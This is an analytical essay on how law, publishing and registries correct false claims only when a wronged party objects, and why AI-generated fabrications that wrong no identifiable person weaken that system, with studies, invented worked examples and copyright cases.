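# Institutions that correct false claims only when a wronged party objects, and what AI-generated content does to them

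## How correction by objection works

In correction by objection, an institution lets a claim stand and examines it only if someone challenges it. Much of law, publishing and online commerce works this way. A court considers whether a newspaper article is defamatory only if its subject sues. The editor of a scientific journal takes the author's word that the experiments happened. A review site publishes a customer's account of a meal that its staff did not witness. The alternative is inspection, in which the institution checks claims on its own initiative, as tax auditors and food hygiene officers do.

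Waiting for objections takes little effort, and it can work well where a false claim usually hurts a specific person, such as a writer whose book someone else claims to have written. Generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) weakens this system by adding to the number of claims and by making it easy to produce false ones that wrong no identifiable person, so no one objects.

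When a publisher prints a novel with a name on the cover, bookshops, libraries and readers treat the person named as its author, though none of them watched that person write it. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a person whose name appears on a work "in the usual manner" is presumed to be its author "in the absence of proof to the contrary" and can sue for infringement. If a book carries no real name, the publisher acts for the author until the author comes forward and establishes the claim. If the name on the cover is false, nothing happens until the true author notices and complains. She brings evidence such as drafts, dated files and perhaps a witness, and if a judge finds that she wrote the book, the impostor loses the credit and usually some money.

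### The four parts

The book case has four parts that recur wherever institutions correct by objection: a claim that the institution accepts by default, an objection from someone with standing, a ruling on that objection, and a sanction if the claim turns out to be false. The sanction may be damages, a retraction, a deleted review or a closed account. It repairs some of the harm to the person who complained and gives everyone else a reason not to make false claims. An institution that examines few claims needs this deterrent to limit falsehoods among the claims it doesn't examine.

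A presumption is a rule that treats a claim as true until someone produces evidence against it. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, quoted in *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022), described it as a supposition that "must stand good until some sufficient reason is adduced against it". Presuming a claim does not require believing it. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) describes the presumptions that courts use as practical instructions on how to proceed until someone meets a particular evidentiary burden. A judge who presumes a defendant innocent may privately think him guilty, and a librarian who catalogues a novel under the name on its cover needs no opinion about who wrote it.

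The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is insufficient. A presumption in favour of a claim puts this burden on the objector, which matters most when neither side has much evidence. For example, if the true author wrote a book by hand and lost the manuscript in a fire, an impostor who has claimed the book may well keep it.

Standing is the right, under law or an institution's rules, to bring an objection. A reader who suspects that someone plagiarised a novel can write to a newspaper, but she cannot sue on the author's behalf. Restricting standing keeps courts from having to hear cases brought by uninvolved people, and it tends to leave a case with someone who has both a motive to pursue it and the documents to win it. But a false claim that wrongs nobody with standing goes unexamined, however many people doubt it.

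### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists compare inspection to a police patrol and objection to a fire alarm. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to put so little effort into watching federal agencies. Magazinnik summarises the paper's two methods of oversight in *The Bureaucracy*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course. In police-patrol oversight, members of Congress and their staff read documents, commission studies, make field visits and hold hearings, all of which is costly. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress lets citizens and interest groups do the watching by giving them access to information, standing to challenge agency decisions in court, and help in acting together.

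McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms and have good reason to. Alarms shift the work of monitoring onto interest groups and direct attention to decisions that bother constituents, where a legislator can earn credit for stepping in. On this view, Congress may control its agencies closely even if it sends out few patrols. In practice, Congress also does a good deal of oversight that no complaint prompted.

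Correction by objection is fire-alarm oversight applied to claims instead of agencies, and it has the weaknesses that later writers found in alarms. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, pointed out that the people who sound alarms are by definition affected by the decision, so Congress cannot just take their word. Commenting on a model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, she wrote that an alarm is believable when sounding it takes money or effort, when lying may bring a penalty (an established lobby group has a reputation to lose), or when Congress knows that the complainant wants the same outcome as it does. An institution that lets people object anonymously, without expense or effort, gives up the first two reasons to believe them.

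Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call the people who raise alarms sentinels and review further problems from the literature. One is crying wolf. They cite a model in which a dissenting appeals judge flags so many marginal decisions that the Supreme Court stops paying attention. Another, from the economist Canice Prendergast, is that people complain only about errors that hurt them. Students complain to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low, but never when the assistant marks them too high. Clients of a public agency likewise protest when it refuses them a benefit and keep quiet when it grants one they did not deserve. A professor who relied only on complaints would conclude that the assistant's errors were always too harsh. In general, an error sets off no alarm if it favours the person who made the claim and does no noticeable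 harm to anyone else.

Cameron and Gordon's analysis of elections adds a condition on the ruling, which is that voters must be able to verify an alarm with almost no effort. Otherwise the accused politician calls it fake and the voters often disregard it. Judges and journal editors can put more effort into checking than voters can, but only up to a limit.

### Why waiting is often sensible

An institution that waits for objections will leave some false claims standing. Whether that is a mistake depends on what it would cost to catch them. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before it, and names four factors that should decide between them: whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the person at fault could pay for the harm, how likely that person is to escape a suit, and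 what each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs favour waiting for objections in many everyday disputes about claims. For example, a book's true author knows far more about who wrote it than any official could find out, and investigating every new title would be very expensive when nearly all covers name the right author.

Patents are an example of this kind of correction. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), Lemley replied to critics who wanted US examiners to weed out more bad patents. Examiners read every application, but at the time they spent only about eighteen hours on each, spread over two or three years. That included searching for prior art, the earlier inventions and publications that would show the idea was not new. The examiner also had the burden of proof, and had to write down reasons for a rejection but not for an approval, so the office in effect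 presumed that the applicant was right. When courts later reached a final judgment on a patent's validity, they found it invalid 46% of the time.

Lemley answered that most bad patents do no damage. Owners sued over at most about 2% of patents, and fewer than 0.2% reached a trial. He estimated that perhaps 5% were either litigated or licensed for royalties, and admitted it troubled him to have only an estimate for so important a number. Nearly two-thirds of patents lapsed early because their owners stopped paying maintenance fees, the largest of which was $2,910. Companies had obtained many others to impress investors, to fill an internal quota, or to have something to bargain with if a rival sued.

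He then estimated the cost of a proposal to double the examiners' time. He assumed that this would raise the cost of obtaining a patent by half and reduce applications by a tenth, and that patents, lawsuits and licences would fall by a tenth as a result.

| Lemley's yearly estimates | 18 hours per application | 36 hours per application |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 275,000 | 247,500 |
| Cost of applying for patents | $4.33 billion | $5.85 billion |
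| Cost of lawsuits and licensing | $2.62 billion | $2.36 billion |
| Total | $6.95 billion | $8.21 billion |

Society would pay $1.52 billion more for examination to save $262 million later. Lemley also tried more generous assumptions. If the extra hours let examiners catch all of the 46% of patents that courts would have struck down, the saving would rise to $1.21 billion, still less than the added cost. For savings on licensing alone to cover that cost, owners would have to license more than 80,000 new patents a year, over half of all those issued. Lemley argued that the money would do more good in the few disputes that matter, where lawyers and experts already spent hundreds or thousands of hours on validity. Those disputes also bring out facts that an examiner would miss, because much of the most relevant prior art consists of past sales and uses that appear in no searchable database.

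Wasserman and Frakes later concluded from new estimates, in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), that giving examiners more time would more than pay for itself in lower litigation and application costs. If they are right, the Patent Office should have been examining applications more thoroughly. They disagree with Lemley about the quantities, but both sides compare the cost of checking everything with the cost of fighting over the few claims that matter.

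Lemley's conclusion also depends on the fact that a bad patent does most of its harm when the owner asserts it against a competitor, who then has money at stake and a reason to look for the flaw. That is why he could treat unasserted bad patents as little more than clutter. A false medical result, like many other false claims, can do harm without being asserted against anyone, because doctors read it and believe it.

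### The conditions it relies on

Correction by objection depends partly on false claims taking money or effort to make, which keeps their number within what objectors and judges can handle. Lemley estimated that seeing a patent application through cost between $10,000 and $30,000, and he expected a higher price to deter some applicants. Forging a novel or a clinical trial by hand took skill and weeks of work. Generative AI directly weakens this condition. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer, describes the courts as one of the settings where AI reduces the money and effort needed to produce a claim without improving the claim's quality.

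Correction by objection also requires a wronged party, an identifiable person or body that the false claim harms. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) showed formally that the chance of never being sued weakens the incentive that liability creates. Without a wronged party, there will almost certainly be no suit.

The wronged party then has to find out about the false claim. An author whose novel reappears under another name, in a language she cannot read, may never learn of it. Large organisations are more likely to find out. In the version of the Lupia and McCubbins model that Bawn describes, the organised interest group learns what an agency's proposal would do without spending anything, while the unorganised group has to spend resources to find out.

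Finally, objecting has to be worth the trouble. When Lemley wrote, taking a US patent case through trial and appeal cost each side a median of $1.5 million. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges saw a "grave imbalance of incentives" between a patent's owner and a potential challenger, according to the blog post *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004). A challenger alone pays to defeat a bad patent, but its victory frees every other company in the industry too, so each company has a reason to wait for another to act. Procedural rules can also discourage objections. In 1999 Congress gave competitors a new way to contest a patent inside the Patent Office, but those who used it could not argue about the patent's validity in court afterwards. According to Lemley, virtually no one used it. The incentive is weakest when harm is diffuse, meaning spread so thinly over many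 people that none has reason to act. If ten thousand readers each waste three dollars on a worthless guidebook, they lose thirty thousand dollars in total, but none has lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

Suppose a cheat gains *G* from a false claim that costs *C* to make, and faces a sanction *S* with probability *p*. Cheating is profitable whenever *G* is greater than *C* + *pS*. The probability *p* is the product of four chances: that a wronged party exists, finds out, objects and wins, each given the one before. If any of these is near zero, so is *p*, and a harsher sanction does little to deter cheating. Using AI to produce the claim can also lower *C*.

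Outsiders find it hard to measure the correction rate *p*, the share of false claims that are corrected because someone objected. They would need to count all the false claims, and a false claim that nobody contests leaves no record of having been false.

### Counterparty-free content

Suppose a chemist copies a colleague's article, changes the title and publishes it under his own name. The colleague works in the same field, so she has a fair chance of coming across the copy. Her earlier publication date makes her case easy to prove, and an editor can settle the matter by comparing the two texts.

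Now suppose the chemist makes up the experiment instead. He describes, in his own words, compounds he never mixed and plots measurements nobody took. His claim is as false as the plagiarist's and probably does more harm, since the copied article may at least report something that happened. But no victim will write to the journal, because there is no earlier author to recognise her work and no one else was in the room.

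The invented paper is counterparty-free content, meaning content whose false claim copies, names and displaces no identifiable person, so nobody in particular can object. If the chemist had copied a paper, its original author could have complained. If he had attributed an invented quotation to a real professor, the professor could have complained. If he had claimed someone else's discovery, the person who made it could have complained. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because his invented paper may win him a job that an honest applicant would otherwise have got, but she has no way of knowing this and could hardly prove it. Chemists who waste a month trying to build on his result are also harmed, but each is more likely to blame their own technique than to accuse a stranger of fraud.

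People fabricated things long before language models, but copying used to be the quickest way to produce a plausible book or article, and copying wrongs the original author. A language model can write new text on request that need not match any particular source, so inventing now takes about as little effort as copying.

Any falsehood in AI-made content lies in a claim that someone attaches to it, about who made it, what somebody observed, or who is speaking. A romance novel sold as machine-written deceives nobody, and a researcher who ran her experiment and had a model tidy the English has made no false claim about the experiment. But a memoir may carry the name of a person who wrote none of it, a clinical trial may have had no patients, and the grandson asking for money on the telephone may be a stranger with a cloned voice. The real grandson is a wronged party and can object once he hears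 of the call, whereas the trial has nobody in his position to object.

A claim about who made a work can also matter legally, because US copyright does not extend to purely AI-generated material, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. But authorship is only one of the claims that can be false. Software that detects machine-written text cannot establish whether a trial had patients. It may flag an honest researcher who used AI to tidy their English and miss an invented trial written without AI.

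## How often wronged parties object, and what AI changes

The correction rate, written *p* until now and *q* from here on, is the product of four probabilities, each given the one before:

*q* = P(a wronged party exists) × P(she notices) × P(she objects) × P(the objection succeeds)

Multiplying the steps' success rates makes *q* lower than people tend to expect. If every step succeeds nine times in ten, about a third of false claims still go uncorrected. If victims notice only one false claim in fifty, *q* is at most 2%, however fair the judges are.

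### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path from an injury to a complaint into three stages. Naming is recognising that an experience was harmful. Blaming is holding another person or organisation at fault for it, which turns the injury into a grievance. Claiming is taking the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. The paper's example is a shipyard worker who installs asbestos insulation. For a long time, such workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. A worker names his injury when he comes to see the breathlessness as a disease. He then blames his employer or the company that made the insulation, and claims compensation.

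In the formula, noticing covers both naming and blaming. An author whose sales fall may put it down to a bad year and have nobody to complain about, because she never learns that someone is selling her novel under another title.

According to Felstiner and colleagues, most cases drop out at these early stages, before they reach any institution. People don't realize they have been injured, or don't blame anyone for it, or complain to their friends but never to the person responsible. The researchers call this "grievance apathy", by analogy with the political apathy of people who don't vote, and warn that anyone who studies only lawsuits will miss it.

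The scheme begins with an injured person, so it assumes there is a wronged party. It also leaves out complaints against no one in particular, such as grumbling about the weather. Counterparty-free content is the opposite case, where someone is at fault but there is no identifiable victim.

The stages also affect one another. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* reviews 572 articles that use or cite the naming, blaming and claiming scheme, and describes a messier process in which institutions and culture help determine which problems become disputes. A newspaper reader who expects the editor to ignore her may never write in, so a low chance of success also lowers the chance of an objection. The formula is therefore more reliable for describing what happened than for predicting what would happen if one step improved.

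### How often people act on a grievance

Figures for the later steps come from *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981), an article in the same journal issue. It reports a January 1980 telephone survey of about 1,000 households in each of five US federal court districts. Interviewers asked about 33 types of problem over the previous three years, from defective goods to trouble with a landlord, and generally dropped those with less than $1,000 at stake. About 40% of households had at least one grievance that qualified. The table shows what happened to 1,000 grievances in the stages that came next.

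| Per 1,000 grievances | All types | Injury or damage | Discrimination | After a divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the other side for a remedy | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Met refusal or resistance | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Used a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Went to court | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Most people with a substantial grievance objected, at least to the other side. Miller and Sarat took this as evidence against the view that Americans put up with bad treatment. But only one grievance in twenty reached a court, and the others ended in private agreement or without a result.

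Discrimination was the exception, since seven in ten people with such a grievance asked for no remedy. Another 27% had complained without asking for anything. The article suggests several reasons. Someone an employer has unfairly turned down needs a job more than a ruling, and may not want to work there anyway. People who assert themselves get a reputation as troublemakers even if they win. The law was also fairly new, and many victims could not tell whether it covered their case.

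About two-thirds of the people who asked for a remedy got at least part of it. Miller (1983), in *Erratum for "Grievances, Claims, and Disputes"*, reports that a programming error had swapped full and partial recoveries in the injury cases. After the correction, 55% of all claimants got everything they asked for, 13% got part of it and 32% got nothing. Multiplying the share of grievances that led to a claim by the share of claims that recovered something shows that nearly half of all grievances ended in some remedy. For discrimination, where 58% of claimants got nothing, only about one in eight grievances did. Injury claims did best, with 85% paid in full, probably because insurance companies settle them by routine.

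Even one in eight is too high an estimate of *q*, because the survey started with people who had already noticed a problem and blamed somebody for it. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, pointed out that such research cannot record injuries that nobody perceived. To learn how many victims notice, a researcher must find victims without relying on them to come forward.

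Hospital records provide one estimate of how often wronged parties object. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, took a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984. Reviewers read the records to identify patients injured by negligent care, and the researchers matched the sample with the state's malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients with these injuries, eight had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the rate was 1.5% (confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

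The gap between 1.5% and the 86% of injury victims who sought a remedy in the household survey exists partly because the survey counted any request to the other side, while the hospital study counted malpractice claims. This difference probably does not explain the whole gap, because a patient who recovers slowly after an operation usually has no way of knowing that the surgeon made a mistake. The hospital study also found that most of the claims patients filed concerned events that the reviewers had not classed as negligent injuries.

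Victims of consumer fraud have better reason to know they were deceived. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases the victim complained to someone beyond family and friends, and this share barely changed between surveys. Victims most often complained to the seller or manufacturer (30%), but a seller who set out to cheat has little reason to correct a false claim. About 12% went to a bank, card company or other payment provider. Only 4.8% went to a government agency or to a Better Business Bureau, a private body that collects complaints about firms.

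The rate varied with the type of fraud. Among people who found a charge for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, compared with fewer than 20% of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair. An unexplained charge is easy to spot on a card statement, while a customer whose computer still runs badly may think the computer is old. An easy procedure does not guarantee objections either. On YouTube, uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of automated copyright claims, though most of those claims may well be sound.

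### Corrections in newspapers

Newspapers mostly learn of their errors when somebody writes in, and the people who appear in a story are well placed to spot its mistakes. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, measured how well this works using 3,600 locally written news stories from ten US dailies. Researchers had sent a questionnaire to one person named in each story who had witnessed or taken part in the events. About 69% replied, according to an article in Slate, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of the stories that drew a reply. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of the 1,220.

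Maier reports in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that the sources of 130 of the flawed stories said they had told the newspaper about the error, and that the newspapers published four corrections in response. So about 11% of sources objected, 3% of those objections succeeded, and objections from sources led to a correction in roughly one flawed story in 300. The newspapers published the other 19 corrections without any report from the source. A story had nearly a 2% chance of correction if its source kept quiet, not much worse than the 3% chance if its source complained.

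Maier took the stories from a larger study of 22 newspapers with Philip Meyer, in which they also asked sources why they had not reported errors. Many thought the error was too trivial. Others thought a correction would do little good, and some feared that the newspaper would retaliate. Most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error. In 2009 the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman discovered a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few dating from 2004.

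Maier's figures probably make newspapers look worse than they were. He let sources decide what counted as an error, and most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated the method abroad and found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories, against 48% in the United States. In both countries the most common errors were misquotations and inaccurate headlines. A source and a reporter can honestly disagree about these, so an editor who rejects such a complaint may be right.

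The numbers are also small. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected*, a summary of Maier's conference paper, reports that 23 corrections were too few to establish whether newspapers were more likely to correct serious errors. With four successes in 130, the true success rate could easily be half or double the 3% he found. The questionnaire asked people to look for mistakes, so his data cannot show how many had noticed them unprompted. But the main finding holds even if only one in ten of the flawed stories contained an indisputable error, because 23 corrections would still cover fewer than a fifth of those stories.

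### An invented example

None of these studies measures all four probabilities for one set of false claims, so the numbers in this example are invented. In a hypothetical public register of photographs, anyone can enter a picture and state that they took it. Picture editors and courts treat the entry as true until someone objects.

The register receives 500 false entries a month. In 95% of them, the cheat has entered a photograph by someone who can object. Most of the rest are old pictures whose photographers died without heirs. Half of the photographers who can object notice the false entry, 40% of those object, and the register upholds 80% of the objections. It therefore corrects 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 15.2% of false entries, or 76 a month. The staff can hear up to 200 objections a month, and 95 arrive.

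Now suppose cheats get software that automatically finds and enters other people's photographs, and false entries rise tenfold to 5,000. The wronged photographers send in 950 objections. The staff still hear only 200 and uphold 160, so the correction rate falls to 3.2%.

Suppose instead that the number of false entries stays at 500, but most cheats stop copying and use an image generator to make pictures that they claim to have taken with a camera. Now only 20% of false entries wrong a particular photographer. The other three probabilities are unchanged, so *q* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, again 3.2%.

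| False entries in a month | Ordinary month | Ten times as many | Mostly generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Wrong a particular photographer | 475 | 4,750 | 100 |
| Photographer notices | about 238 | 2,375 | 50 |
| Photographer objects | 95 | 950 | 20 |
| Staff hear the objection | 95 | 200 | 20 |
| Register corrects the entry | 76 | 160 | 16 |
| Correction rate | 15.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

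More staff would solve the problem of volume, because if the register could hear all 950 objections, it would uphold 760 and the rate would return to 15.2%. Hiring would not help with the generated pictures, since the existing staff already hear every objection and have time to spare. A manager who counted complaints in the register's records would see them drop from 95 a month to 20, and might reasonably conclude that people had become more honest.

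The tenfold rise is an assumption, but the number of claims is growing in places that check them by hand. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026). Most of the increase came from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without sending them to reviewers. Those manuscripts were not necessarily false, but they still took up editors' time. Invented papers are increasing too.

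A count of claims can also understate the work they cause. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) considers institutions that limit how many applications each person may submit. Applicants who use AI can put more into each application with little extra effort, so the total work may exceed an institution's capacity while the number of applications looks steady. The paper predicts that this will happen more slowly in fields that depend on physical work, such as clinical trials, because AI cannot generate that part of a submission. This protects institutions from overproduction by honest researchers, but not from people who invent trials, because they can generate the entire submission with AI.

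*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models academic journals with a fixed amount of human attention. In the model, automated checks shorten the wait for a decision only if the time they save, together with the papers they screen out, outweighs the human work that additional submissions bring. By the same reasoning, extra staff at the photograph register would restore the correction rate only as long as their number grew in step with the false entries.

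### When a false claim pays

The correction rate also affects how many people cheat. Suppose a false entry in the register earns the cheat 100 if it stands, but costs him 1,000 through a fine and the closure of his account if the register corrects it. If the register corrects a share *q* of false entries, his average profit per entry is 100 × (1 − *q*) − 1,000 × *q*. This is positive whenever *q* is below 100/1,100, or about 9.1%.

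In the ordinary month, with *q* at 15.2%, a cheat loses an average of 67 on each false entry, so a sensible one stays away. At 3.2%, with the same fine, he gains an average of 65. When the register is short of staff, profitable cheating attracts more cheats, which lowers *q* further. If false entries doubled again to 10,000 and the staff still upheld only 160 objections, *q* would fall to 1.6%.

Raising the penalty can make up for a shortage of staff, but it doesn't work when there is no victim to object. At a correction rate of 3.2%, a loss of a little over 3,000 would make cheating unprofitable again on average. That rate is the average for the month of generated pictures, and it hides a large difference between cheats. A cheat who copies a living photographer's work that month has a 16% chance of being corrected (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8) and loses an average of 76. A cheat who enters a generated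 picture keeps the 100 every time, however large the penalty, because nobody will object.

Fraud should therefore move towards claims that wrong nobody in particular. This prediction assumes that cheats have some idea of the risk and can choose between methods, and that an invented claim earns about as much as a stolen one. The last assumption is not always true. A picture may be worth stealing because the photographer is famous, and someone who wants to trick a particular grandmother out of money has to pose as her real grandson.

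Identity fraud shows something like this shift. In ordinary identity theft, a criminal opens accounts in a real person's name, and that person can object once the bills arrive. Synthetic identity fraud uses a person who does not exist. CFO Dive describes how criminals combine real and made-up details into a new identity, slowly build up a credit history, then borrow and disappear. If one of the details is somebody's real identity number, its owner may eventually find out. Otherwise nobody receives a stranger's bills. The lender is wronged because it loses money, but it learns of the problem only after the payments stop, and the case may look like an ordinary unpaid debt.

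US lenders lost $6 billion to synthetic identities in 2016, an average of $15,000 per case, according to a Federal Reserve paper described in Digital Transactions' *How IDs Invented out of Whole Cloth Have Become a Fast-Growing Scourge*. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) calls generative AI a "volatile accelerant" of the problem and cites an estimate by FiVerity, an anti-fraud company, that losses passed $35 billion in 2023. The two totals come from different estimators, so they cannot show a trend. In a narrower series, losses on unsecured credit rose from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*. One of the two companies behind that series, Mitek Systems, sells identity checks, so it has an interest in the result.

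This growth fits the prediction but doesn't prove it, because better tools alone could have made both kinds of fraud more common. To show that criminals are switching, one would need to see ordinary identity theft shrink, or grow more slowly, as synthetic fraud grows.

### Harm to nobody in particular

A false claim that wrongs nobody may not need correcting. If a hobbyist registers an AI-generated image of a sunset and nobody ever looks at the entry, the false entry does no harm, and investigating it would waste an official's time. Lemley made a similar argument about unused patents.

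A claim can harm many people without wronging anyone in particular. Suppose a news agency sells the register's pictures as records of real events, and 40,000 readers form a mistaken idea of a flood because the photograph of it came from an image generator. No single reader has lost anything that a court would recognise, but some may have given money or cancelled a journey because of that mistaken idea.

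When consumer fraud spreads harm across many people, few of them complain, even though they have standing and a seller to blame. Raval's *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* compares the numbers of victims and complaints in four US law enforcement cases. In every case, there were several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims. In Anderson's surveys, fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. These buyers lost small sums and may blame their own lack of willpower. A low number of complaints therefore doesn't show that a seller did little harm.

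Raval found that areas with more victims also produced more complaints, so an agency could still use a handful of complaints to decide where to look, though it would learn almost nothing from them about the size of the problem.

False claims can also reduce trust in the true ones around them. In the newspaper studies, Porlezza and colleagues found that sources who spotted more factual errors in a story rated the whole newspaper as less credible. The correlation was modest, at −0.24 in the United States and −0.17 in Switzerland, and causation may run partly the other way, since people who distrust a newspaper may look harder for its mistakes. If the errors do reduce trust, honest reporters at the same newspaper lose credibility too. So would honest photographers in the imaginary register once editors learned that many entries were false.

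Whether a claim with no counterparty is worth correcting therefore depends on how many people rely on it and what they do as a result. Nobody needs to inspect a generated sunset that no one buys, but an invented drug trial can lead to patients getting a useless medicine, and most of them will never know why they didn't improve. No one will object in either case, so objections can't help identify which claim matters.

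### Cheaper noticing and objecting

The people whom false claims harm can also use AI, which could raise two of the four probabilities. A photographer can have software search the web for copies of her pictures. A patient can ask a chatbot whether his treatment sounds normal, and a customer who struggles to write official letters can have one drafted in a minute. If AI made noticing and objecting as easy as it has made cheating, correction by objection might not weaken.

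Making it easier to object seems to lead to more corrections. The *New York Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, after it began inviting corrections by email and a toll-free telephone number. According to the Slate article, the newspaper had become more willing to hear about its errors and had not simply made more of them. National Public Radio, a US broadcaster, adopted a vigorous policy of finding and correcting mistakes in 2008. It then posted nearly as many errors in one month as in the previous two years, according to Nieman Reports. That policy included looking for mistakes as well as receiving complaints, so easier objection can explain only part of the increase.

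People already use AI to complain. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) looked for machine-assisted writing in 687,241 complaints that consumers sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between January 2022 and August 2024. The Bureau forwards these complaints to the companies concerned. Growing AI use among complainants does not establish that more victims now complain, since some who used AI would have complained anyway.

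AI could greatly increase corrections in the photograph register. Suppose AI raised the chances of noticing and of objecting to 0.9 each. The correction rate for copied photographs would rise from 16% to 65% if the staff could hear every objection. With 500 false entries, 95% of them copied, the photographers would send in about 385 objections a month, but the staff could hear only 200. They would correct 160 entries, or 32% of the total, which is still twice the original rate. A few more staff would raise it further. For claims that wrong an identifiable person, AI may well make correction by objection work better than it ever has.

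Several things limit this gain. Institutions tend to adopt new tools more slowly than the people who write to them. *The New Pro Se* describes this in the courts, where a litigant can start using a chatbot today but a court must deal with procurement rules, ethics standards and doubts about reliability. Groundless objections also become easier to make. If the register with 5,000 false entries received 950 mistaken or malicious objections on top of the 950 sound ones, and heard them in order of arrival, about half of its 200 hearings would go to the groundless ones. It would then correct 80 entries, and *q* would fall to 1.6%. Making it easier to complain also does little where the institution ignores complaints, as the ten newspapers mostly did.

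The help may also go to the wrong people. Felstiner and colleagues argued that efforts to widen access to courts, such as free legal advice and small claims procedures, assist people who already know that someone has wronged them, and may increase inequality if wealth and education decide who gets that far. A tool that drafts complaints has the same limitation. It can't help an author who blames her falling sales on a bad year unless another tool first finds the stolen edition of her novel.

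The most serious limit of copy-detection software is that it needs an original. It can compare every new entry in the register with a photographer's archive and alert her to a match. A generated picture matches nothing in anybody's archive, so there is no one to alert. An institution could run software that tries to recognise generated pictures, but that would be inspection, which the institution would have to choose to do and pay for.

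Better tools for victims would therefore increase the incentive to invent rather than copy. If the probabilities that a victim notices and then objects were each 0.9, and there were enough staff to hear every objection, a cheat who copied a photograph would lose an average of 613 per entry, up from 76, while one who entered a generated picture would still earn 100.

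## Copyright claims and the presumption of authorship

Copyright begins when an author writes down or records a work, so no official checks who the author was. Article 15 of the Berne Convention instead presumes that the person named on a work is its author. The rule also covers a pseudonym that leaves no doubt about who is using it, and a film company whose name appears on its film. Another article stops member countries from demanding registration before they protect a foreign work. In most of the world, an author whose name is on the cover can therefore sue without an official record of authorship.

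In 2004 the European Union put the same rule into Article 5 of its directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. The article also extends the presumption to holders of related rights, such as performers and record companies, so a label's name on a recording is enough to begin a case.

The United States also has a copyright register, and the owner of an American work normally has to register it before suing. Under section 410(c) of the copyright statute, a registration certificate obtained before publication or within five years after it is prima facie evidence of the copyright's validity and of the facts stated in the certificate, including who wrote the work. Prima facie evidence is sufficient unless the other side rebuts it. If the owner registers later, the judge decides how much weight the certificate deserves.

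### What a copyright office checks

An examiner at the US Copyright Office reads the application, looks at a copy of the work and decides whether copyright protects that kind of work. Under the Office's manual, the *Compendium of U.S. Copyright Office Practices*, examiners are to accept the applicant's facts unless they are implausible or conflict with the file, the Office's records or the examiner's own knowledge. Examiners don't ask for drafts or compare the work with earlier ones. Lemley defended patent examiners for spending only eighteen hours on an application, but even they did far more than copyright examiners do.

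The penalties for lying are light. An applicant who knowingly makes a false statement risks a fine of up to $2,500. A court can also disregard the certificate, but only if the applicant knew the information was wrong and if the Office would have refused the application had it known. In 2022 the US Supreme Court decided in *Unicolors v. H&M* that an applicant who made an honest mistake about the law did not have that knowledge.

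This system was designed for disputes in which a rival author exists. A novelist whose book is registered under someone else's name can produce the manuscript as evidence. When someone registers a novel that a chatbot wrote for them, the evidence against the claim is mostly their own chat history, and there is no wronged author to ask for it.

Even without a rival author, someone who claims an AI-generated novel as his own could be challenged if he sues a company for copying it. The company's lawyers will want to show that he didn't write it, and a judge can order him to hand over his files. But the company has to suspect AI before it knows what to ask for, and he can avoid the risk by never suing. He can sell the book and collect royalties for years without facing anyone who has both a reason and a right to test his authorship.

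### How the Copyright Office learns about AI

In September 2022 the artist Kristina Kashtanova applied to register *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book whose pictures came from the image generator Midjourney. The application named Kashtanova as the author and did not mention AI, and the Copyright Office registered the book. Soon afterwards officials found social media posts in which Kashtanova described how the comic was made. They wrote to ask for an explanation and said they might cancel the registration.

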